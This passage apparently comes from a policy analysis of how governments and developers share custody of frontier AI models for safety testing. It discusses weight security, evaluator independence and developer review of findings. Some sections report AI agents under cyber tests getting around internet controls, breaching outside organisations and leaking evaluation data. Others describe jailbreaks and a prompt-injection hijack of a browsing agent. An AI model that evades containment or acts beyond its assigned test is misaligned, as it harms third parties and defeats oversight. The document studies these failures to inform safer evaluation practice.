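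| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor | – | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
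| Access persistence | An evaluator's access stays open after it should have ended, and someone exploits it | Medium | – | High | High |

Google supported the study, which covered only private evaluators and independent researchers and excluded testing by government regulators. Applying its ratings to government tests is therefore an inference. The inference seems reasonable for a risk such as a stolen login, which an attacker can use in the same way whoever owned it. It is weaker for theft of the weights, because a government may vet its staff better than a small evaluator does but also attracts more capable spies.

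If the ratings carry over, query access brings only the risks in the first column. Evaluators at the developer's offices or in an enclave may also read or change the model's internals. A government with its own copy has all four kinds of access. The high rating for jailbreaks through queries matters less than it seems, since developers often ask evaluators to break the safeguards or give them a version without safeguards.

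The ratings don't account for where the evaluator works. The theft risk from reading a model's internals is rated high whether the evaluator uses an escorted laptop or owns the disks. The ratings also mostly concern what the developer could lose. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model but focus on human actions, and they don't rate the risk that a developer learns an evaluator's secret questions.

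Past leaks suggest that where model weights are held matters a great deal for their security. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A Mistral model leaked in early 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models seem to have leaked from copies that the developer had given to approved recipients, though two cases are little evidence of how secure weights would be with governments.

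### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), introduced the scale that people in the field now use to discuss how well a developer protects its weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins.

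| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
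| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, in shielded buildings |

The examples for SL5 come from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion.

Tighter security can make a deep evaluation harder. At SL3, a developer should allow only simple forms of access to the weights, through a small amount of trusted code. An evaluator who wants to run new code on the model's internals would need an exception. The SL5 draft would require staff to test and sign all code before it runs near the weights. A developer that improves its security may give evaluators less freedom, unless it builds and approves their tools in advance.

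Anyone with authorised access is a potential insider threat. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. If a developer is still at SL2, an embedded evaluator adds one more person to a group the developer can't fully guard against.

### The levels that developers and governments reach

Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, puts most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The 2026 newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Neither estimate comes from a published audit. If they are about right, a leading state could probably steal a developer's weights with enough effort.

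There isn't even a rough public estimate of where government facilities fall on RAND's scale. Future versions of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* are meant to compare its requirements with Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. For now, nobody can convert a government accreditation into one of RAND's levels. An accredited building may have excellent controls on visitors, yet an administrator could still copy the weights from a server's memory.

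Governments do have advantages. They can investigate people more thoroughly than companies can, and the task force isn't sure private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. The task force also bases its building requirements on the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools in leaks that became public in 2016 and 2017. Those tools resemble model weights in that anyone who gets a copy can use them.

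Government facilities also vary widely. Los Alamos protects nuclear weapons secrets, while CAISI ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, which was fine because anyone could download the model. A developer deciding whether to transfer its weights needs to know about the particular building, network and staff.

Nobody appears to have reached SL5 yet. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme to give the US government and American companies the option of reaching it. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

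### The risk from a second custodian

A transfer gives thieves a second place to look for the weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer has a 5% chance of losing its copy to theft in a given year and the government has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069, or 6.9%

The transfer raises the yearly risk by 1.9 percentage points, even though the government is more secure than the developer. A very secure facility would add less risk, but it couldn't bring the total below 5%, because the developer still has its own copy. The total could fall only if the government also helped the developer improve its security.

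The two risks may not be independent. Suppose the developer and the government use the same cloud company, and one percentage point of each side's risk comes from a flaw that would expose both copies. The chance of at least one theft is then about 6.0%, which is less than the sum of the two risks because the sum counts thefts through the shared flaw twice. But a shared supplier can also increase the developer's own risk above 5%, if the transfer brings in a contractor who can reach both copies.

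The sum also assumes that the government keeps its copy all year. If the government's 2% risk is spread evenly over the year, a copy kept for 30 days carries a risk of about 0.17%, and the total falls to about 5.2%. The lower total holds only if officials delete every copy and if moving and installing the weights is no riskier than storing them. A government that received a new model every month would hold valuable weights nearly all the time.

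Some thefts would also do more harm than others. A thief who took a reduced-safeguard version wouldn't need to remove its refusals. Someone who stole an unreleased model could use it to find software flaws before defenders could look for them.

The specific percentages deserve little weight. RAND's experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers with different resources, but they didn't estimate the yearly risk for any company or government.

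### Stolen logins and ideas

An attacker may not need to steal the weights to use a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says an unauthorised group reportedly got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. A government evaluator's login could be even more valuable, since it might give access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

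If someone steals a login, the developer can cancel it, a remedy that doesn't exist for stolen weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts after the test. They also want evaluators to have rules for storing transcripts, because someone could use the transcripts to train an imitation of the model.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make models better, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of these trade secrets are small enough for a person to remember, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give them away. The report identifies 44 ways to obtain such secrets and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them.

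Working at the developer's offices puts secrets such as training methods at greater risk than query access does, although the weights stay where they are in both cases. A company can stop evaluators from exporting files, but they will still remember the training methods they learn about. This may help explain why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team.

Transferring the weights can also reveal the model's architecture, because a recipient might be able to infer it from their structure. But officials who receive only a finished model would probably learn less about how the developer trained it than an embedded evaluator would.

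### Keeping the test secret

The arrangements that best protect the weights tend to protect secret test material least, because the developer can read whatever evaluators send to its machines. An enclave can prevent this, subject to the hardware weaknesses described earlier. Giving the government its own copy of the model can also prevent it.

The model itself could also leak the test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, some of them copied private evaluation data stored there into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Government custody of the weights wouldn't prevent such a leak if the agents had an internet connection. Running the model on a machine physically cut off from the internet would protect the test much better.

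The results need protection as well. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results high for accidental exposure, and note that results can reveal a model's known weaknesses. A transcript of a successful cyber test could also help an attacker who had never used the model. With query access, both sides may hold a copy.

### Models that reached real systems in 2026

Models took unauthorised action against real organisations during tests run by OpenAI, tests of Anthropic's models and tests run by AISI. The table shows who hosted each test.

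| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | AISI's July runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the model | OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic | Probably the developers |
| Host of the test environment | OpenAI | Probably outside evaluators in at least some cases | AISI |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Possible because of configuration errors | Deliberately open |
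| Changes afterwards | Stronger isolation, tighter control of the weights and more monitoring of models' reasoning | A halt to external cyber tests and a pause in riskier training | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks on the tasks |

OpenAI was running internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, mainly on a research model it never planned to release. The agents reached Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account at another, unnamed service.

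OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It then shut down and encrypted the research model, according to an update that month (OpenAI, 2026).

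The design of the test seems to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they kept trying.

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. The halt suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside evaluators ran some of the faulty tests.

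Irregular, a private company that runs cyber evaluations, paused its tests after an agent operated on a live website. The company notified those affected and fixed the configuration, according to Noqta (2026). OpenAI has said it will review network access, isolation and the rules for stopping a test when outside evaluators run high-risk evaluations.

AISI's case is the most relevant to governments because a public body ran the test environment. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are only a rough guide because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

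The agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them so they could download tools. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes that they didn't break out of AISI's test environment. The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alert caught it on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

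As at OpenAI, apparently impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI now checks that the intended solution works, and it requires staff to justify internet access. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

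Developers and governments both failed to contain their tests in these cases, so the cases don't give a clear reason to prefer either as host of the test environment. They give a much better reason to keep agents off the internet and monitor them while they work. AISI's later Zero Energy test suggests that a cyber evaluation can still be useful without internet access, because the Astra models solved it offline.

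A classified network with no outside connection would protect the public better than the set-ups that failed, but an agent could still attack other computers on the same network. If an agent did in a government facility what OpenAI's agents did on the company's research cluster, it might reach secrets unrelated to the test. Officials would therefore need to test such agents on separate machines, not on a supercomputer that also holds nuclear weapons data.

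An advantage of query access is that either side can stop a dangerous run without waiting for the other. The developer can switch off the model, and the government can switch off the tools the model uses. This only works if someone is watching, and the July agents ran for three days with the developer's filters off and no live monitoring at AISI.

### How the four arrangements compare on security

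| Arrangement | Weights and trade secrets | Secret test material | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | The weights stay with the developer; a stolen login is the main added risk | Weak, because the developer can read the test | Depends on the evaluator's test environment, which can be offline except for its link to the model |
| Work at the developer's offices | The weights stay put, but evaluators may learn valuable methods | Weak, unless evaluators leave secret questions out | Depends on the developer's test environment |
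| Secure enclave or remote research environment | Good against ordinary intruders; an enclave is weaker against whoever has the machine | Good in a sound enclave; weak if the developer operates a research environment | Good if both sides block outside connections and approve a way to monitor the agent |
| Transfer to a government facility | Adds a second custodian whose security level is not public | Strongest against the developer | Strongest on a truly isolated network, though the government's own systems need protection |

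Suppose officials want to know whether a new model could break into a classified network. They could build a replica of the network and run the model beside it on an isolated government machine. This would hide the replica from the developer and keep the model off the internet, but the weights would have to be moved to that machine. Foreign spies would badly want the weights of a model that could pass the test. If officials used query access instead, the weights would stay with the developer, but the replica's secrets would pass through the developer's servers.

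Officials could reduce the risk by first testing the model on a fictional network through query access. If the model failed badly despite enough time and good tools, they might decide that the classified test could wait. If it succeeded, they could ask for a copy of the model for 30 days and use it only for questions that depend on the real network's design.

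## Independence from the developer and from politics

Anyone who controls part of a test can influence the result, however well the weights are protected. Developers have a motive to do so because a bad finding can delay a product. Governments have motives too, since they may want to help a national company, gain an advantage over an ally or use the model themselves. Some of the clearest interference with government testing in 2026 came from the White House.

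### Five parts of independence

The table scores each arrangement on who chooses the tests, who supplies the model and tools, who pays, who can end access and who controls the conclusion. Outsiders can check these five things, but not a general promise of independence. The scores assume that the evaluators are officials. A score of 0 means the developer decides, 1 means the two sides share control, and 2 means the evaluator's side decides. The scores are judgements about typical terms, so a particular agreement may be better or worse.

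| | Query access | Work at the developer's offices | Enclave or research environment | Transfer to a government facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | 1: any prompt, but only the functions on offer | 1: often limited to agreed topics | 1: any prompt, but new code may need approval | 2 |
| Model and tools | 1: the developer's model, the evaluator's tools | 0: the developer supplies both | 1: the developer's model, tools that both sides accept | 1: the developer's model and set-up, the evaluator's tools |
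| Payment | 2, if officials pay for their usage | 2 | 2, if officials pay their share | 2 |
| Ending access | 0 | 0 | 0 if the developer runs the machine, 1 if a third party does | 2 for this copy, 0 for the next model |
| Conclusion | 1: officials keep the transcripts, but the agreement may limit publication | 1 at best: the evidence stays on company machines | 1: both sides agree on what may leave | 2, unless the agreement gives the developer a say |

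Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a zero on one measure can make the others irrelevant. For example, an evaluator who may run any test learns nothing about a model that the developer withholds. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the first US agreements with the two companies were not legally binding, so they offered little protection against this.

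The payment row looks reassuring because it covers only dependence on the developer. Officials also depend on their own government's budget, and a transfer increases that dependence. CAISI, now CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the Zero Energy range, 1,000 long runs through an API would cost about $168,000, or 1.7% of CAISSI's budget. To do the same work in four days on its own machines, the centre would need at least 13 large servers. At an illustrative $400,000 each, they would cost $5.2 million, more than half its budget. The centre could reuse the servers, but it would first have to persuade the government to pay for them.

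### Is the tested model the one that people use?

Even an evaluator that scores high in every row might test a different model from the one the developer deploys. The developer could keep training the model after the test, compress its weights to save money, or change its instructions and filters. It could also deliberately supply a better-behaved model for the test, though an innocent change is more likely.

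In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. When LMArena added the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd. People noticed because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could compare the two versions. Outsiders can't make that comparison directly with a closed model.

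It would help if the developer signed a hash of the weights file before the test. At release, somebody could compute the hash of the model on the public servers and compare the two to check whether it is the model that was tested.

It is difficult to decide who should compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model released to the public. Evaluators with query access never see either file, so they have only the developer's statement of what the hash is. That statement still has some value, because the developer can't change it later, and an inspector or a court could use it to expose a substitution. Evaluators at the developer's offices could compute both hashes themselves if the company let them. A government with its own copy can verify which model its officials tested, but not which model customers receive, because the public service runs on the developer's machines.

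A fingerprint can also be too strict or too lenient. Compressing the weights changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically, while a new system prompt can change the model's behaviour without affecting the hash. The signed record should therefore include the settings and filters. Reduced-safeguard versions are harder to deal with because, if the developer made one by retraining the model, its weights differ from the public version's and the fingerprints can never match. Evaluators would need a record of how the developer made one version from the other.

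Attestation, the signed hardware report of what an enclave has loaded, could let evaluators check whether the model they tested is the one the public uses. The test enclave could include a hash of the weights in its report, and the public service could run in enclaves that do the same. Evaluators would then compare the hashes without seeing the weights. The developer would have to run its public service on suitable hardware, which is a much bigger commitment than running a single test in an enclave.

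Evaluators can also repeat part of the test after release, using an ordinary account under a neutral name so that the developer can't give them special treatment. Suppose a model answered 60% of 1,000 questions correctly before release. If nothing has changed, chance alone will usually keep the difference between the two scores within:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

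A score of 54% on the second test would be good evidence that the model or something around it, such as a filter, had changed, but a score of 58% would not. This assumes the two tests are independent. Comparing answers question by question could detect smaller changes. But the method is poor at finding rare behaviour. If the released model sabotages one run in 10,000 and the tested version never did, 1,000 runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing the sabotage.

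Evaluators can compare the two versions more precisely by using token probabilities. Further training slightly changes these probabilities for most prompts, so evaluators might need only a few hundred prompts to detect the training. They would need an interface that shows the probabilities for both versions, which many public services don't provide.

| Remedy | What it can show | What the evaluator needs | Where it fits best |
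|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint | Whether two sets of weights are identical | A way to hash the tested and the released weights | The developer's offices; a government copy covers only the tested model |
| Attestation | Which weights and code a machine loaded | Enclaves for both the test and the public service | Secure enclaves |
| Retesting | Whether behaviour has changed noticeably | An account on the released service | Any arrangement, through query access |

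Retesting is the only one of the three that a government can do without the developer's cooperation. A sensible minimum would be a signed fingerprint before the test and a partial retest afterwards. But evaluators can retest a model only if its release is open to them, and in September 2026 AISI had no way to join the release of Anthropic's newest Mythos model.

### The withholding of models from AISI

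In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had used both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By autumn AISI no longer had that position with Anthropic.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, and AISI had not received it for testing. The institute had not missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US companies. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants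 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

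A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official added that the policy applied to every new frontier model, because the developers were American. The security reason is plausible, since a model that finds flaws quickly endangers whoever patches last. It would justify a short delay better than an open-ended one, and only if US agencies were using the time to patch.

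Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". But the company withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the request became public, so the timing is less clear than this suggests. Anthropic's statement about coordinating with the government makes a connection likely, but the company never confirmed one. Around the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. US agencies may already have finished their own review by then, so AISI's test doesn't disprove the official's claim of a consistent policy.

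AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He pointed to the Astra test and wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked jumps in capability across the industry. The British government also played down the problem and said it was working closely with Washington. Both were accurate about OpenAI, but neither explained how AISI would assess a model it couldn't obtain.

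The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. When a reporter asked how long this access would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

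Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, since 40 days passed between its launch and the reported reversal, and AISI seems to have lost all access to that model in the meantime. The gap may have been shorter or irrelevant for the models launched on 22 September, because AISI could presumably test the public versions as a customer. It still lost time and the chance to use reduced-safeguard versions of those models.

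### Would a copy have protected AISI?

If AISI had held the weights of Mythos 5, it could have kept testing that model but would have learned little about Mythos 5.1, the model it lacked. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least five models between 1 and 22 September, so holding a copy of each would have required at least five deliveries in about three weeks. The developer or the White House could have refused any of them.

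A transfer might have been easier to block than query access. In June the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials who object to Britain querying a model would presumably object more strongly to Britain holding a copy, which they could never switch off.

A copy in London would have been more useful during the June dispute, because it would have kept running when Anthropic turned off both models for all customers. AISI would still have had to decide whether to use it against the US government's wishes, knowing that it would soon need the next model.

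A political agreement didn't protect access either. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain, agreed in 2025, sets out the two countries' intention to use their expertise in evaluations to "advance our collective security". The memorandum only states intentions. A binding contract with Anthropic would have been easier to enforce against the company, but it probably couldn't have overridden an order from the US government.

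British ministers could lobby Washington for AISI, an advantage that neither a contract nor a copy of the model could provide. Narayan reportedly pressed for the reversal himself. But an institute that needs ministers to win back its access has a reason not to embarrass them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promoting Britain as a place for AI innovation at the time, and a harsh report on an American model might not have helped. There is no evidence that this affected AISI's findings.

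### Restrictions on CAISI and its public reports

The US government controlled AISI's access, and its own centre, CAISI, has not been independent of it either. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to people familiar with the matter. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites these sources. CAISI continued to test models internally. The same sources said the White House had told it to take down its May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

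The centre's leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after he had run it for only a few days. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

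White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In November, the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The restriction on publishing may not have been complete. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, about a month after the reported instruction. One document isn't enough to establish a policy, but if officials allowed reports on Chinese models and held back reports on American ones, readers would get a distorted picture even if every published number were correct.

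Critics quoted by La Nación fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a small agency with a White House patron may get the computing power it needs but lose the freedom to publish what it finds.

OpenAI has lobbied for the centre to have more resources and a bigger role. The company may value competent testers, and it has reason to fear a slower process run by security agencies. Still, a centre that depends on a developer's political support to survive has a new reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Congress would reduce this pressure by giving the centre a larger budget for a fixed number of years.

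### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Under the executive order, the NSA's director sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models cross it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), combining these roles weakens the scheme's credibility because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Mistakes in government tests are likely enough to make secrecy a concern. AISI missed a misconfigured router when it reviewed the Zero Energy range, and outsiders know about the error because AISI published it. A similar fault in a secret NSA benchmark could lead the agency to label the wrong models for months.

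The NSA has a third role as a user of these models. If a model is labeled covered, the government can receive it before other partners do, so an agency that wants early access has some reason to set the threshold low. Developers could respond by leaving the voluntary scheme, and that risk would limit the incentive.

Combining standard-setting and judging isn't unusual, however, as US road-safety officials both set standards for cars and crash-test them. The more important difference is that they publish the test data, so carmakers and independent engineers can dispute it. The NSA can't publish detailed cyber tests without helping attackers, but the administration has also refused to release less sensitive material. It declined to produce key documents about the testing framework despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration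 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked companies to hold models back from AISI.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. They would assess the evaluations, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take time but considers the delay manageable, though even one extra week would use up almost a quarter of a 30-day review.

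The proposal does more for independence from developers than from the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a centre could still catch technical errors, but it might hesitate to tell its main customer that a designation was wrong. Its advice would be more credible if it also went to the congressional intelligence committees, or if the NSA had to give written reasons for rejecting it.

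Huston's statement in June predates this criticism and doesn't address whether one official should hold both roles. There are probably few people outside the NSA who know enough about advanced hacking to judge its benchmark. Supporters of the current arrangement could use this to defend it, but it is also a reason to give those few people a formal role.

### Does government custody make an evaluator independent?

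Government custody of a model keeps the developer from interfering with a test under way, as supporters say. But the government still depends on the developer for the next model and for most of the documents and know-how that make a copy useful.

Holding copies of the models doesn't reduce political control over a government tester. If CAISI had held a copy of every American frontier model in June, the instruction to stop publishing would have worked just as well. The White House could still have removed CAISI's director, and Congress could have cut the agency's budget.

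Custody could even increase political control if the copy sits on a classified network. Officials there would need permission to publish almost anything, and a government could keep an embarrassing result secret for reasons that outsiders couldn't examine. This isn't inevitable, since CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 after running its own copy on unclassified servers. But the tests that most need government custody use classified questions, and outsiders have the least chance of checking those results.

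METR, a private evaluator, has no custody of Anthropic's models and works on the company's hardware, but it may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. In 2026 it was arguably freer than CAISI to tell the public what it had found, even though CAISI had government backing. METR still depends on Anthropic for access and could lose it after a critical report, so it isn't simply the more independent of the two. Because a government agency and a private evaluator depend on different people, the company or the White House would find it harder to suppress a finding that both evaluators had made.

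## Developer review of government findings

Government testers usually show a developer their results before the public sees them. This lets the company fix flaws, and it may catch mistakes in the results. But the company can also ask for changes to the draft, and if it controls access to its next model, it has some leverage to get them.

### Four powers

"Review" can mean any of four powers, and an agreement can grant some of them without the others.

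| Power | Why a developer might reasonably have it | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing findings early | It can fix a flaw before attackers read about it | It can publish a flattering account first, or lobby ministers to soften the report |
| Correcting facts | It may know that the testers had the wrong settings or a faulty version | It can pass off a disagreement about the conclusion as a factual error |
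| Redacting confidential matter | A report might reveal trade secrets, customers' data or a working attack | Readers may need the missing details to judge the risk |
| Blocking publication | Publishing before a repair could put users in danger | The public may hear only about good results |

The case for blocking is the weakest. A short delay gives the developer time to repair a flaw, and redaction protects secrets, so a developer rarely needs a veto as well. But a delay with no deadline can work like a veto, because the developer can always ask for time for another repair.

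It is hard to limit a developer's review to factual corrections. If testers report that a model solved 36% of a set of tasks, the developer can show that the number is wrong, but it can only disagree with a judgment that the model's safeguards are weak. A complaint that the test was unrealistic falls between a factual correction and a disagreement, and the testers should decide whether it changes their conclusion.

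### From draft to publication

Neither government has published a standard procedure, but accounts of past tests suggest that a finding goes through roughly these stages:

1. The testers check their results and draft the finding.
2. The developer reads it and comments.
3. The developer repairs the flaw, or decides not to.
4. The testers try the attack again, along with variations on it.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model.
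6. The government, the developer or both publish an account, or nobody does.

A short testing period can leave too little time for the fourth stage, retesting. Suppose a government has a model for 30 days and plans 12 for testing, three for writing, five for the developer's comments, five for repairs and five for retesting. If the developer takes ten days to comment instead of five, no time remains for the retest.

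How much retesting is needed depends on what the testers want to show. In 2025 CAISI found an attack on an OpenAI product that worked about half the time. If a repair had done nothing, five attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so five failures would be good evidence that the repair had helped. But they would also be consistent with a success rate as high as 45%. The testers would need 59 straight failures to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%, and a slightly different attack might still work.

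### The joint reports of 2024

The American and British institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They tested each model and gave its developer the findings before release, but published the evaluations afterwards. Anthropic released its model on 22 October, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out 28 days later. For o1 the gap was 13 days, according to the dates in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

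In the Sonnet report, two governments were able to publish an unflattering finding about a company that had cooperated voluntarily. The US testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases by using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British testers could also do so routinely. Anthropic presumably knew this when it released the model. The institutes pointed out that other models had similar weaknesses and that companies have other ways to prevent misuse, so the result was not a clear reason to delay the release.

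US AISI and UK AISI did not claim any say over the model's release. In their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. The tests covered only a few subjects, and the findings were preliminary.

The o1 test shows why a developer should be able to comment on facts. The version that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their software to help it recover from errors. They made no claims about other versions and said that one better suited to using tools might have scored higher. A developer that knew about such a fault could reasonably ask testers to mention it. The Sonnet technical report also gives the model's release date as 22 October in one place and 10 October in another, a small mistake that a careful reader at Anthropic could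 have caught. Perhaps nobody at the company saw the final text, since the institutes mention sharing only their "initial findings".

Neither of the institutes' summaries records what the developer said about the findings or whether the testers changed anything in response. The British institute also withheld its biology results for both models without giving a reason. It may have feared that publishing them would help someone make a weapon, so the missing results are not by themselves evidence that a company blocked them.

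### Flaws that the companies reported fixed

In September 2025 the companies described what government testers had found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the more detailed example. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and use a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent. This could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

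OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Its account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

Starting in May 2025, AISI's testers attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then attacked them again after OpenAI had strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product, the enforcement of its rules or the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger.

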